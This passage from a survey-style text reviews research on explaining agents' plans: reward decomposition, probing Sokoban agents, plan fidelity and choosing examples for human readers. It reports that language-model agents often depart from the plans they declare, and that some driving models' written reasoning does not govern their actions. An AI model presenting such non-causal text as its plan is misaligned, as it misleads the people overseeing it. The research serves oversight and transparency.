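Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, split the Q-value by time instead of by state. Their method, temporal reward decomposition, gives the network N + 1 outputs for each action. The first N are the expected discounted rewards at each of the next N steps, and the last is the expected sum of all later discounted rewards. The outputs add up to the ordinary Q-value, so the agent can choose actions as before. The separate rewards cannot be recovered from that sum alone.

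In their example, a drone can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down, so the two routes look similar. The decomposed values are [0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26] for up and [0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81] for down. From these, a user can see that both routes give 4 points before discounting, and that the drone prefers to go down because the coins come sooner.

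To train the network, the method compares the first output with the reward the agent actually receives. It compares each later output with the output one place earlier in the network's prediction for the next state, because a reward five steps away now will be four steps away after the next move.

An existing agent can serve as the teacher for a new agent that has these outputs. Towers and colleagues did this for three Atari games, and the new agents slightly outperformed their teachers, with scores of 399 against 387 in Breakout, 1,444 against 1,324 in Space Invaders and 2,756 against 2,433 in Ms. Pacman. Training ran about 10% slower. The explanations describe the new agent rather than its teacher, although the two had similar Q-values.

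With N = 40, the graph for Space Invaders has a peak every 8 or 9 steps, when the agent expects to hit an alien. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the peaks come about every 15 steps. Training limits rewards to between −1 and 1, so in these games a peak's height is also the agent's estimated probability of getting a reward at that step. The first peaks are tall and narrow, and the later ones spread over several steps.

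None of this shows the user which actions the agent will take, because different action sequences can produce the same rewards at the same times. The Breakout graph shows when the next brick should break but not where the paddle will go. For the grid robot, the decomposition would be eight entries of −1 followed by zeros, which reveals the length of the trip but is identical for all nine routes. The method is more useful for showing a developer that an agent expects a reward at a time when none is possible.

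### Finding a plan inside the network

Belief maps and reward decomposition both require changing how the agent learns. An ordinary agent might also form plans without being designed to. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for such plans in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 board with walls. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

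The agent is "model-free", meaning it has no separate world model to run forward. Its network is recurrent, so it carries a memory from one move to the next. The memory has the same layout as the board, with three layers that each hold 32 numbers for every square. The network performs three rounds of computation before each move. After 250 million training steps, the agent solved 97.3% of new levels. It also solved more of the hard levels when the researchers made it stand still for a few steps first, which suggested it was using the time to plan.

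Bush and colleagues guessed that such a plan would consist of facts about individual squares, and tested for two of them:

- Agent approach direction: from which side will the agent next step onto this square, if it ever does?
- Box push direction: in which direction will the agent next push a box off this square, if it ever does?

For each square, the answer is up, down, left, right or never. To see whether the network contained these answers, the researchers trained linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers for each possible answer. Each probe took as input only the 32 numbers for one square in one layer, so it had 160 weights and little capacity to compute a route itself. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on another 1,000.

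They measured success with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a probe finds most of the squares with a given answer and rarely gives that answer for other squares. For box pushes, probes on the second layer scored between 0.91 and 0.93 on each of the four directions. For the agent's own movements, probes on the third layer scored between 0.80 and 0.84. Control probes that were given only what was on the square, such as a wall or a box, scored 0 on three directions and at most 0.31 on the fourth. Giving them the eight neighbouring squares as well raised their scores for box pushes to only about 0.4.

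Bush and colleagues then drew the probes' predictions on the board as arrows. The arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, and they changed as the network computed. In one level, the first arrows led a box through a short corridor, where it would have cut the agent off from another box. A few rounds later, the arrows led the same box along a longer route that left the corridor free. Several paths grew at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets, which the researchers compare to a search from both ends.

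A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the researchers also changed the arrows to see whether the agent would follow them. They built levels with a short and a long solution. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the agent's memory at the squares of the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction at the first square of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random patterns of similar size. The table gives the success rates.

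| What the researchers changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, probe's pattern | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random pattern | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's path, probe's pattern | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's path, random pattern | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random patterns also worked in about 30% of cases, so merely disturbing the network can send the agent on a detour. The probe's patterns still did much better in every layer. The researchers marked only the first square of the long route and the agent found the rest, which also counts in favour of the probe's patterns. The evidence comes from a narrow set of puzzles, as the 200 levels of each type were 25 handmade layouts in eight orientations.

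### Arrows instead of a list

Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores a plan as a list of actions, one for each coming step. They trained linear probes on a layer's whole memory to predict the agent's action between 1 and 10 steps ahead. These probes had 10,240 weights, 64 times as many as the probes for single squares, but they did only slightly better than controls given only the board. The researchers conclude that the agent does not plan by forming a sequence of actions. The network could still store such a list in a more complicated code that linear probes can't read, but there is no evidence that it does.

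An explainer that showed this plan to a person as "right, right, up, push left" would be adding an order that the probes did not find. It would also have to guess parts of the sequence, because the arrows record only the next visit to each square. If the agent will walk into a dead end and come back, the arrows show only the way in. They also don't show which box the agent will move first, which matters because one box can block another in Sokoban.

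Drawing the arrows on the board is better because it shows each box's intended target and route, which is probably what a person most wants to know. If they also need the order, the explainer can run the agent in a simulator and present the result as a prediction.

Some arrows are also missing or point the wrong way, and the three layers can show different plans at the same moment. Bush and colleagues found fewer errors in the routes of boxes than in the agent's own path, and the agent almost always corrected them later. They suspect that many of these errors are intermediate plans the network forms before its final one. A display should therefore prioritise the box routes and refresh after each move.

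### Reading the plan without a probe

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied a separately trained Sokoban agent of the same design and read its plans without probes. Each of the network's three layers has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number per square. They inspected all 96 channels one at a time and identified 59 that represent paths. When a channel for "box moves right" is active on a square, the agent plans to push a box right from there. Erasing what these 59 channels carried over from the previous step reduced the agent's solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%.

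Some of these channels are short-term and predict moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and some are long-term and predict moves beyond that. If two boxes are due to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel holds the later push until the earlier one is over, and then the network transfers it to a short-term channel. The agent still doesn't number its moves, but it does separate nearer moves from later ones, so an explainer could draw the two kinds of arrow in different shades.

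Taufeeque and colleagues also worked out how the network builds a path. Certain connections copy an arrow one square further in the same direction, and weaker ones let it turn a corner. Walls add negative values, which stop the path and can travel back along it to erase a dead end. If two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other. The copying connections encode how each move changes a position, so the network learned part of a world model even though it was trained without one. The researchers found the same mechanisms in four more networks they trained independently.

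An explainer needs to know this to answer a question such as "Why did you take the short route?" For a classical planner, the explainer can answer that the other route is longer. This network extends all paths at a similar speed instead of comparing their lengths, so the two ends of a short route usually meet first.

Changing the channels also controlled the agent better than changing the representations found by probes. Changing the box channels could redirect the agent's next action in 86% of cases, compared with 83% for the box probe. For the agent's own path, the figures were 53% for the channels and 21% for the probe. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the difference to probes also giving weight to channels that only correlate with the plan.

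Finding such plans takes expert work, although AI systems can now do some of it. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave a group of AI research agents the trained Sokoban agent and asked whether it plans, without giving them the published results or web access. The research agents recovered 8.3 of 11 findings on average, but they did not discover that the Sokoban agent searches from both ends. They did better at probing than at interventions. Their underlying language models may have been trained on the original paper, so this is weak evidence of independent discovery.

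### Other networks

It is unclear how common such plans are. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a Sokoban agent with a different kind of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) mentions a chess network in which researchers detected good moves up to three turns ahead, counting both players' turns. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) reports planning-like behaviour in model-free agents that forage for food and avoid predators. Sokoban is especially convenient because the network's memory has the same layout as the board, so it is obvious where to draw the arrows.

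Researchers have also looked for plans in language models, where it is easy to mistake a prediction for a plan. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, point out that a probe could predict many future outputs of a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, although counting requires no planning. They say a model plans only if it internally represents a later word, and that representation both causes the model to produce the word and shapes the words leading up to it. For example, to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", the model must already represent "accountant". Among the Qwen-3 models they tested, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, did this consistently. In rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance but seldom built the line towards it.

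The method used to read out a plan can also produce one that the agent doesn't have. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) decodes an agent's complete route through a grid world all at once. A decoder that predicted one step at a time could use its own earlier predictions to continue a sensible route, even if the agent's network contained only a vague route.

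Results for language models conflict. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) finds that most of the models it examined carry information about the coming rhyme at the line break, but use the last word of the previous line instead when they write. An explainer that displayed the rhyme decoded at the line break would often predict the next line's rhyme correctly, even though the decoded information had no influence on that line.

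## How often does an agent do what its plan says?

An agent may not carry out the plan it shows. Plan fidelity is how closely the agent's later trajectory matches that plan. It can be low for several reasons, and each calls for a different response from the person who read the plan.

The world may differ from the agent's model of it, as when the gust of wind pushes the grid robot into (4,3). The agent may also replan even if nothing unexpected has happened, as AlphaZero does before every move. Or the stated plan may never have governed the agent's actions. Suppose a language model writes a plausible route for the robot while a separate policy controls the robot's movements. The route and the trajectory will often agree because both lead to the goal, but editing the route would not change where the robot goes.

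Comparing an agent's plan with its trajectory shows that the agent departed from the plan, but rarely why. To test whether a plan governs an agent's actions, researchers have to change the plan and see whether the actions change too, as Bush and colleagues did with the arrows in their Sokoban agent.

### Whole plans and single steps

Small error rates add up over a long plan. If an agent takes the planned action 95% of the time at each step, and the steps are independent, it has a 0.95⁸, or about 66%, chance of completing an 8-step plan exactly, and about a 36% chance for a 20-step plan. Real steps are not independent. A robot that has left its route is usually in the wrong cell for the next instruction too, so departures cluster, and agents complete more plans exactly than they would if the steps were independent.

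The result also depends on what one counts. Suppose the robot shows the route in the earlier table and makes the first move, then after each move picks at random among the shortest routes that remain. It will follow the whole displayed route only one time in six. On average it will make about 71% of the planned moves at the planned time. It will always reach the goal in eight moves, so an observer could rely on the plan for the robot's arrival time but not for its route.

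### Five moves ahead in Sokoban

Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested how much knowing an agent's plan helps to predict what it will do. They trained four agents to play Sokoban. MuZero uses a learned world model to run a tree search. Thinker also has a learned world model, but it learns how to use it instead of following a fixed search procedure. DRC has no world model and uses the same kind of recurrent network as the agent that Bush and colleagues studied. IMPALA is an ordinary model-free agent that shows no sign of planning.

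For each agent, the researchers trained separate neural networks to predict the agent's next five actions from the current board and the agent's current action. A prediction counted as correct only if all five actions were right. Some of these networks also received information from inside the agent. For MuZero, this was the most visited line of its search. The researchers could record that line as a series of boards because they had given MuZero a world model that predicts boards instead of latent states.

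After training on 50,000 examples, the predictor for MuZero got all five actions right 40% of the time without the plan and 87% of the time with it. If the five actions were independent, that would be about 83% and 97% per action. Thinker's plans improved the predictions by a similar amount. For DRC and IMPALA, the activity inside their networks improved the predictions only moderately. Chung and colleagues could not tell whether this activity contained plans or just described the board in a more convenient form.

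MuZero probably followed its plans exactly no more than about 87% of the time. The 87% is the predictor's score, and a well-trained predictor could have matched the true rate by copying each plan, or beaten it by learning when a plan was likely to change. Replanning probably caused most of the departures, because MuZero ran a new search before each move, while the puzzle involved no chance, the agents always took their top-rated action, and the world model was accurate.

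These predictors were also networks rather than people. A network trained on thousands of rollouts can learn which of their details matter, but a person who sees only a handful may not.

DRC and IMPALA have no search to inspect, so Chung and colleagues trained a world model alongside each agent and ran the trained policy in it for five steps. Predictors given these rollouts did better than predictors given the plans of MuZero and Thinker. The world model was so close to the real puzzle that the simulated agent behaved almost exactly like the real one.

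A rollout of this kind shows the agent's habits rather than its intentions, but here it predicted the agent's actions better than MuZero's planned line did. This makes sense because a rollout applies the policy again at every step, whereas MuZero's line comes from a single search and omits the later ones. An explainer could simulate those later searches too, but the researchers did not try this because it would have required a world model that could run for ten steps instead of five.

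They also used the predictors to forecast whether the agent would step onto a randomly chosen blue tile within five moves. The tile had no effect on the agent's reward. MuZero's and Thinker's plans improved these predictions, but the network activity of DRC and IMPALA did not, probably because those networks did not need to represent the tile. A plan that includes predicted states can therefore help answer some questions about things the agent ignores.

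### When the world model is wrong

Chung and colleagues then made the world model inaccurate in three ways:

- They made the model much smaller. In one example, it predicted that a box would pass through a wall.
- They cancelled the agent's action at random 25% of the time. The world model was deterministic, so it could not represent this. All of five moves take effect only 24% of the time under these conditions.
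- They displayed the character up to one square away from its true position, so that neither the agent nor the model could be sure where it was.

In these settings, action prediction generally lost less accuracy for the agents with internal plans than for the agents that the researchers simulated. The researchers suggest that a search can still choose sensible moves if it predicts rewards and values well, even if it predicts the board incorrectly. A policy running in a faulty simulation, by contrast, receives boards unlike any from its training and may behave strangely. For the blue tile, neither method was consistently better, because even a correct list of actions doesn't help much if the model is wrong about where they lead.

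This comparison uses one puzzle and, in the degraded settings, one trained agent of each type. It still suggests that explainers could reasonably prefer a simulation of the policy if the simulator is very good, and the agent's own plan otherwise.

### Plans that language models write

Many language-model agents work in a loop called ReAct. The model reads a record of what has happened so far and writes its next action, then a program carries out the action and adds the result to the record. If the record begins with a plan, the model can take it into account, but nothing in the loop forces it to.

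In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) checked whether agents carry out such plans in order. They gave three language models 2,179 tasks from four benchmarks: household chores in a text simulation (ALFWorld), tasks on websites (Mind2Web and WebArena) and software bugs (SWE-bench Verified). For each task, the model chose a type of plan and wrote one, then worked in a ReAct loop with the plan in view.

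Afterwards, a rule-based program discarded the parts of the plan that did not describe actions and tried to match each remaining step to something the agent had done. The agent passed if every step had a match and the matches came in the planned order, even if it took extra actions in between. For example, one agent planned to fetch a mug from the countertop, clean it at the sink and put it in the coffee machine. It had to try two countertops to find the mug, which the rule allows. The rule is much more lenient than the Sokoban test, and it does not check whether the actions succeeded.

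The table gives the percentage of trajectories that preserved the plan, averaged over three runs.

| Benchmark | Model | All plans | Under 4 steps | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | Over 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4 | 27.4 | 53.3 | 36.7 | 21.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.6 | 23.7 | 66.7 | 36.5 | 9.5 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| ALFWorld | Gemma 4 | 21.5 | 91.7 | 49.6 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
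| Mind2Web | DeepSeek-V4 | 44.6 | 73.3 | 39.2 | 31.2 | 10.0 | 5.9 |
| Mind2Web | Qwen3.6 | 36.1 | 62.4 | 31.5 | 17.9 | 8.6 | 4.2 |
| Mind2Web | Gemma 4 | 28.2 | 70.1 | 24.8 | 13.4 | 12.7 | 11.3 |
| SWE-bench | DeepSeek-V4 | 25.4 | 33.4 | 25.6 | 15.5 | 21.2 | 0.0 |
| SWE-bench | Qwen3.6 | 23.5 | 47.9 | 22.3 | 13.6 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| SWE-bench | Gemma 4 | 12.1 | 33.3 | 13.3 | 4.1 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| WebArena | DeepSeek-V4 | 67.9 | 84.5 | 68.7 | 64.1 | 45.0 | 24.7 |
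| WebArena | Qwen3.6 | 42.2 | 65.9 | 59.1 | 39.7 | 18.4 | 5.4 |
| WebArena | Gemma 4 | 61.4 | 76.1 | 65.9 | 53.9 | 52.3 | 32.5 |

Oota and colleagues give a range of 22–45% for three of the benchmarks in their abstract, but Gemma's figure on SWE-bench is 12.1%. They give 65.6–69.1% for WebArena in their text, but the range in their table is wider. The figures above come from the table.

In all twelve rows, fidelity falls from the shortest plans to those of 6–7 steps. Part of this fall is expected because longer plans have more steps that can fail. DeepSeek preserved 39% of its 4–5-step plans on Mind2Web, and a constant rate per step would give roughly 26% for 6–7 steps, not far from the actual 31%. The fall is much steeper on ALFWorld. Gemma preserved 50% of its 4–5-step plans, and a constant rate would give about 36% for 6–7 steps, but it preserved only 5%. Longer plans may go with harder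 tasks, and the agents had at most 24 actions per task, so some may have run out of actions before they reached the last steps. Several of the columns for long plans also contain few cases.

The individual percentages are rough. Two people judged 100 of the ALFWorld trajectories and agreed on only 71. Their kappa was 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The program agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other. If people who can see the plan and the full trajectory disagree this often about whether the agent followed the plan, the question is not well defined for plans written in ordinary language.

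A developer can prevent an agent from skipping ahead in its plan by having a program hand the planned steps to the model in order. Oota and colleagues built several such programs. On ALFWorld, agents with a fixed, enforced plan completed 86–93% of their planned steps within the action limit, but completed the whole plan in only 54–73% of tasks.

### Plans that somebody else wrote

Developers often put a standard plan in an agent's instructions. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 trajectories of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model repair software. The standard plan had the same four phases for every bug: navigation (find the relevant code), reproduction (write a test that fails because of the bug), patch (edit the code) and validation (test the repair). Because the agent was given this plan, the results show whether it followed general instructions.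 They are only indirect evidence about whether agents follow plans they write themselves.

The study scores plan compliance as

PC = (PPC × POC × PPF)^(1/3)

PPC is the share of planned phases that occur in the trajectory. POC is the largest number of planned phases whose first occurrences follow the planned order, divided by the number of planned phases. PPF is the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the trajectory together, so it falls if the agent carries out phases that aren't in the plan.

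In one trajectory where the repair failed, the agent spent steps 1–4 on reproduction and steps 5–7 reading the code, then first edited the code in step 8 and first validated the repair in step 10. All four phases occurred, so PPC = 1. The plan puts reading the code before reproduction, so in planned order the phases first occurred at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. Three of these (1, 8 and 10) are in rising order, so POC = 3/4. If the agent did nothing outside the plan, PPF = 1 and PC = 0.75^(1/3), or about 0.91.

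The cube root makes these scores look high. Another agent went straight from navigation to patch and submitted the result. It skipped half the plan, so PPC and POC were both 0.5, but its overall score still works out at 0.63.

The four models differed in how they followed the standard plan. Devstral-small went through the phases in order but often added other work, such as running the software's existing tests. GPT-5 mini tended to skip reproducing easy bugs and to follow the plan more closely for hard ones. DeepSeek-V3 did almost nothing outside the plan but often left out phases or changed their order. DeepSeek-R1 complied least. On a smaller set of harder bugs from another benchmark, compliance fell by 13% on average.

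Liu and colleagues suspected that the plan loses influence as the text fills up with code and error messages, so they repeated it every five steps. All four models then repaired more bugs, but compliance clearly improved only for DeepSeek-V3. The reminders must have helped the other models in some way that the compliance score doesn't measure, perhaps by bringing them back from side issues.

All the models repaired fewer bugs without the standard plan, but removing only its reproduction phase or only its validation phase could reduce their success even further. GPT-5 mini did much worse when the plan left out validation, because it relied on that phase to catch bad repairs. Adding a phase could also reduce success. When the plan began with running the existing tests, DeepSeek-V3 was distracted by the long test output and did worse. The results for DeepSeek-R1 are hard to interpret, because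 it kept issuing commands in the wrong format under several of the altered plans.

In the experiment without a plan, Devstral-small still went through navigation, reproduction, patch and validation in most of its trajectories, evidently because it had learned this routine in training. When a plan told it to edit the code before reproducing the bug, it often reproduced the bug first anyway. Much of its high compliance with the standard plan therefore came from habits that happened to match the plan. High compliance on familiar tasks does not show that an agent will follow an unfamiliar plan.

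### Plans that do not govern the actions

Some driving models write out their reasoning and a decision, such as a left turn, before they output the car's trajectory. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) tested whether the decision makes any difference. They replaced it with an incompatible one from another scene and let the model continue. Its driving score over three seconds barely changed, from 92.56 to 92.39. The same model scored 31.50 before training.

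The trained model relied mostly on the car's speed and recent positions, which it received as text. When the researchers mirrored the car's recent sideways movement, the model still gave correct reasons for a left turn, for example, but then produced a trajectory to the right. They found such a contradiction in every sample they inspected. Nobody would have seen the problem in ordinary driving, because the written decision and the trajectory were usually both correct.

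Written reasoning can also strongly influence what a model does. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, replaced a different model's reasoning with incorrect text, and the model's F1 score for navigation fell from 72% to 12%. The text a model writes before it acts may therefore govern the action or barely affect it, and a reader can't tell which from the text alone.

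The training data seem to explain part of the difference. If the scene already reveals the right decision, the model doesn't need to learn from the plan. *Reasoning as a Distribution* (2026) removed this shortcut for a robot policy by pairing the same scene with opposite decisions, and the plan then had much more influence. In the trials where the robot grasped the object, it took the object to the bowl named in the command 97% of the time for one command and 67% for the other.

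A plan's influence on an agent's actions can also vary within a single task. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers altered parts of an agent's reasoning and measured how its preference among actions changed. The alterations had less effect the more strongly the agent already preferred one action. So a plan may have some influence while the agent is undecided but very little once it has settled on an action.

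### Good departures and honest displays

An agent sometimes does better by departing from its plan. After the gust of wind, the grid robot reaches the goal only if it abandons its remaining moves. Liu and colleagues conclude that strict compliance is "neither necessary nor always beneficial". For each model they tested, they found between 4 and 16 bugs that the model consistently repaired only without the standard plan. The plan told the agent to write a test that reproduced the bug, but the agent wrote a faulty test and then repeatedly failed to satisfy that test. Without the plan, the agent went straight to a correct repair, although it may have remembered the answer from its training.

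Letting an agent revise its plan seems to help only if the model revises well. Oota and colleagues compared enforced plans that stayed fixed with plans that the agent could revise after each step. Revisable plans had the higher success rate in 7 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, including all four with DeepSeek. Fixed plans had the higher rate in the other 5.

Users complain far more about agents departing from the expected course than about agents failing to adapt when circumstances change. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 6,623 failures that people had described on Reddit. In 763 of them (11.5%), the agent departed from the expected course, for instance from a plan that the user had approved. In only 35 (0.5%) did it fail to adapt. These are shares of complaints, not failure rates. The study left out cases in which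 the agent lacked the ability to do the task, and an agent that failed to adapt might easily look like one of those. The share of complaints about agents not following plans and instructions fell from 31% to 21% between January 2025 and June 2026, which may mean that newer models follow them better.

Whether a departure from the plan is acceptable depends on what the user relied on. Suppose the caretaker moves a trolley out of the top row so that the robot can pass. If the robot goes left along row 4 instead, it still arrives on time, but it passes through a part of the building that nobody has checked. A user who approved only the destination has no reason to object, but the caretaker does. An agent should be free to change details the user doesn't care about, but should ask before changing those the approval depended on.

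A display should therefore distinguish steps the agent is committed to from steps it currently expects to take. If the agent replans, the display should give the fidelity developers have measured on similar tasks, for plans of similar length. At 97% fidelity per step, the first three steps of a plan have a better than 90% chance of all happening as shown, but all eight steps of the robot's route have only about an 80% chance. It may be better to show three steps and a destination than eight steps that look equally certain.

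When the agent departs from its plan, the display should report the change and its cause instead of leaving the user to notice it. For example, it could show "expected to be in (3,3), now in (4,3), new route of five moves". If the agent changes its plan when nothing unexpected has happened, the display should report that too, because it means the remaining steps are also less certain.

When a plan is written in words, users also need to know how the text relates to the actions. A program may enforce the plan, the model may only have it as part of its input, or the model may write the text after it has acted. Lin and colleagues found that their driving and robot models performed better when they chose the action first and explained it afterwards, so developers have a reason to build agents that way. Such text can still be a useful explanation, but it did not influence the action, so presenting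 it as the agent's plan would be misleading.

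## Which action sequences should people be shown, given how they learn from them?

A plan covers one trip, but people who work with an agent for months also need some idea of its strategy, meaning what it tends to do across many situations. They usually get this by watching examples. On the grid, an explainer could show them the whole strategy. If the robot follows the three-clause rule given earlier, six routes, starting from (1,1), (1,2), (1,4), (2,4), (4,1) and (5,1), pass through all 22 cells. But a Pac-Man agent or a self-driving car can meet far more situations than anyone has time to watch, so the explainer has to choose a few sequences to represent the whole strategy.

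What people learn from those few sequences depends on how they fill in the rest. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, treat the choice as a teaching problem. The explainer adopts a user model M, which here describes how a person generalises from examples rather than what they believe about the task. It then looks for the set T of k examples from which such a person would best reconstruct the agent's policy:

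maximise ρ(π̂(T, M), π*), with |T| = k

Each example pairs a state with the action the agent takes in it. π* is the agent's policy, π̂(T, M) is the policy that a person described by user model M would reconstruct from the examples T, and ρ measures how similar the two policies are. The best examples for one user model may be poor for another.

### Imitating and goal-inferring readers

An imitating reader expects the agent to do what it did in the most similar state they have seen. A goal-inferring reader works out what the agent wants, then predicts what it will do in a new situation by planning how to achieve that goal. The corresponding machine learning techniques are imitation learning and inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates a reward function from behaviour.

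Suppose both readers have watched the grid robot take the 8-move route in the earlier table, and then a builder removes the wall at (2,3). The imitating reader remembers which way the robot moved from each cell on that route (right from (1,1), right from (2,1), up from (3,1) and so on), so they still predict the same 8 moves. The goal-inferring reader has concluded that the robot's goal is to reach (1,5) in as few moves as possible, so they replan on the new map and predict a 6-move route, such as right, up, up, up, up, left.

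Which of them is right depends on the robot. A planner with an updated map will take a 6-move route. A robot with a fixed policy that depends only on its position will still take the old route, because its input at (1,1) is the same as before.

People mostly expect others to replan. Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016), in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, showed 264 people a map on which a commuter took the shortest available route home, either twice or eight times. When a shortcut then opened, 94% of those who had seen two trips predicted that the commuter would take it, as did 86% of those who had seen eight. Real commuters may be less flexible. Gershman and colleagues cite a study of virtual mazes in which most participants, after nine repetitions, overlooked half of the shortcuts that opened. If people overestimate how readily others replan, they may well make the same mistake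 about a trained policy. An explainer for such an agent should therefore include an example in which the agent fails to adapt.

### From actions to goals

A goal-inferring reader who assumed that the agent never errs would reject the true goal after one clumsy move. Researchers therefore usually assume noisily rational choice, in which better trajectories are more likely but worse ones remain possible:

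P(ξ | θ) ∝ exp(λ R_θ(ξ))

Here ξ is a trajectory, θ is a possible objective, and R_θ(ξ) is the total reward of the trajectory under that objective. λ sets how reliably the agent chooses high-reward trajectories. At λ = 0 all trajectories are equally likely, and as λ grows the probability concentrates on those with the highest reward. On the grid without the wall at (2,3), with λ = 1, any given 6-move route is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as any given 8-move route. With λ = 3, it is about 400 times as likely.

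The observer infers the objective using Bayes' rule, P(θ | ξ) ∝ P(ξ | θ) P(θ), where P(θ) is how likely they thought the objective was beforehand. Suppose they don't know whether the robot is heading for (1,5) or (5,5), and still think both equally likely when it reaches (3,5). The robot then moves left. If it were heading for (5,5), this would make its trip two moves longer than going right. With λ = 1, the move is therefore 7.4 times as likely if the robot is heading for (1,5), and the observer's probability for that goal rises from 50% to 88%.

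Psychologists have used the same idea to model how people understand each other. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, showed people animated figures moving through simple mazes. In separate experiments, participants judged the figure's goal while it was moving, judged afterwards what its goal had been at an earlier point, or predicted what it would do next. Models of this kind could account for people's judgements, provided they allowed for goals that change on the way or include subgoals. In an earlier paper, *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005), they used such a model to predict how an agent will act when its surroundings change, as they do when the builder removes the wall.

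People seem to combine inferring an agent's goal with learning from its past moves. Wise, Charpentier and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive cognitive maps support flexible behavior under threat*, asked 150 people to predict the moves of a virtual predator across several games with different maps. A model that mixed the two ways of learning fitted the predictions best, with an average weight of 0.87 on goal inference, where 1 would be goal inference alone. However, the researchers had told participants that the predator preferred one of three landscape features. This was a strong hint to look for a goal, and people who watch a real agent rarely get such a hint.

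### Examples that separate objectives

Someone who infers an agent's goals from its behaviour learns most from situations in which different objectives lead to different behaviour. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) give the example of a car on an empty road, which keeps its lane at the speed limit whether its designers made it cautious or aggressive. If it has to merge near another car, its choice between cutting in and braking shows how it trades safety against speed.

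The grid has the same problem. With the wall at (2,3), a robot that minimises its moves and a robot that follows a painted strip up column 3 could both take the route in the table. Without the wall, the first robot takes 6 moves and the second still takes 8. One trip without the wall is therefore a better example for this reader than several more trips with it.

Huang and colleagues automated this choice for a simulated car whose reward is a weighted sum of features, such as its distance from other cars. Their program adds traffic situations one at a time, choosing the one that most increases the probability the reader assigns to the true weights. It stops after ten situations, or when no other situation would help. They compared several assumptions about the reader. An exact reader rejects any weights under which the observed trajectory is not optimal. An approximate reader may be unable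 to distinguish similar trajectories, or the best trajectory from one that is nearly as good.

In the user study, examples chosen for one of the approximate readers helped people anticipate the car significantly better than examples chosen for the exact reader. The other approximate readers gave no clear advantage. People did best when the examples also covered every driving strategy, including merging both in front of another car and behind it. A perfect goal-inferring reader wouldn't need to see both, because it could work out from the weights when the car would do each, so the improvement suggests that people partly imitate what they have seen.

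The order of examples can matter too. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a program that keeps an estimate of what a person currently believes about the robot's reward. It picks demonstrations that differ in informative ways from what someone with those beliefs would expect. It also starts with demonstrations that involve only some of the reward's features and adds the rest later.

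### When the explainer assumes the wrong reader

Lage and colleagues tested what happens if the explainer chooses examples for one reader and the other reads them. They used three domains:

- a 9-by-9 grid of coloured tiles, where each of five colours has its own reward, from −100 to 100
- a small Pac-Man board with one food pellet, walls on three sides of it and one ghost
- a simulator of HIV treatment, where the agent sees six biomarkers and decides whether to give each of two drugs

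An algorithm called SCOT selected the trajectories for the goal-inferring reader. Each action the agent takes implies an inequality, because the rewards must make that action at least as good as the alternatives in that state. SCOT collects the inequalities implied by the whole policy, then adds trajectories until the selected set implies all of them. If the reader infers rewards that satisfy these inequalities, the agent's policy is optimal under those rewards.

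A reader who learns by imitation is simulated with a graph that links states by their similarity. The simulated reader predicts the actions in unseen states by spreading the actions it has seen along these links. The selection algorithm adds one example at a time, choosing the one that leaves this reader with the fewest wrong predictions for the states not shown.

Lage and colleagues then gave each summary (the set of chosen examples) to both simulated readers. Each reader generally reconstructed the agent's behaviour best from the summary made for it, and often did notably worse with the other. In Pac-Man, however, the goal-inferring reader did about as well with the imitating reader's summary as with its own. When each reader had its own summary, the imitating reader predicted more actions correctly in Pac-Man and the HIV simulator, while the goal-inferring reader predicted more on the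 coloured grid.

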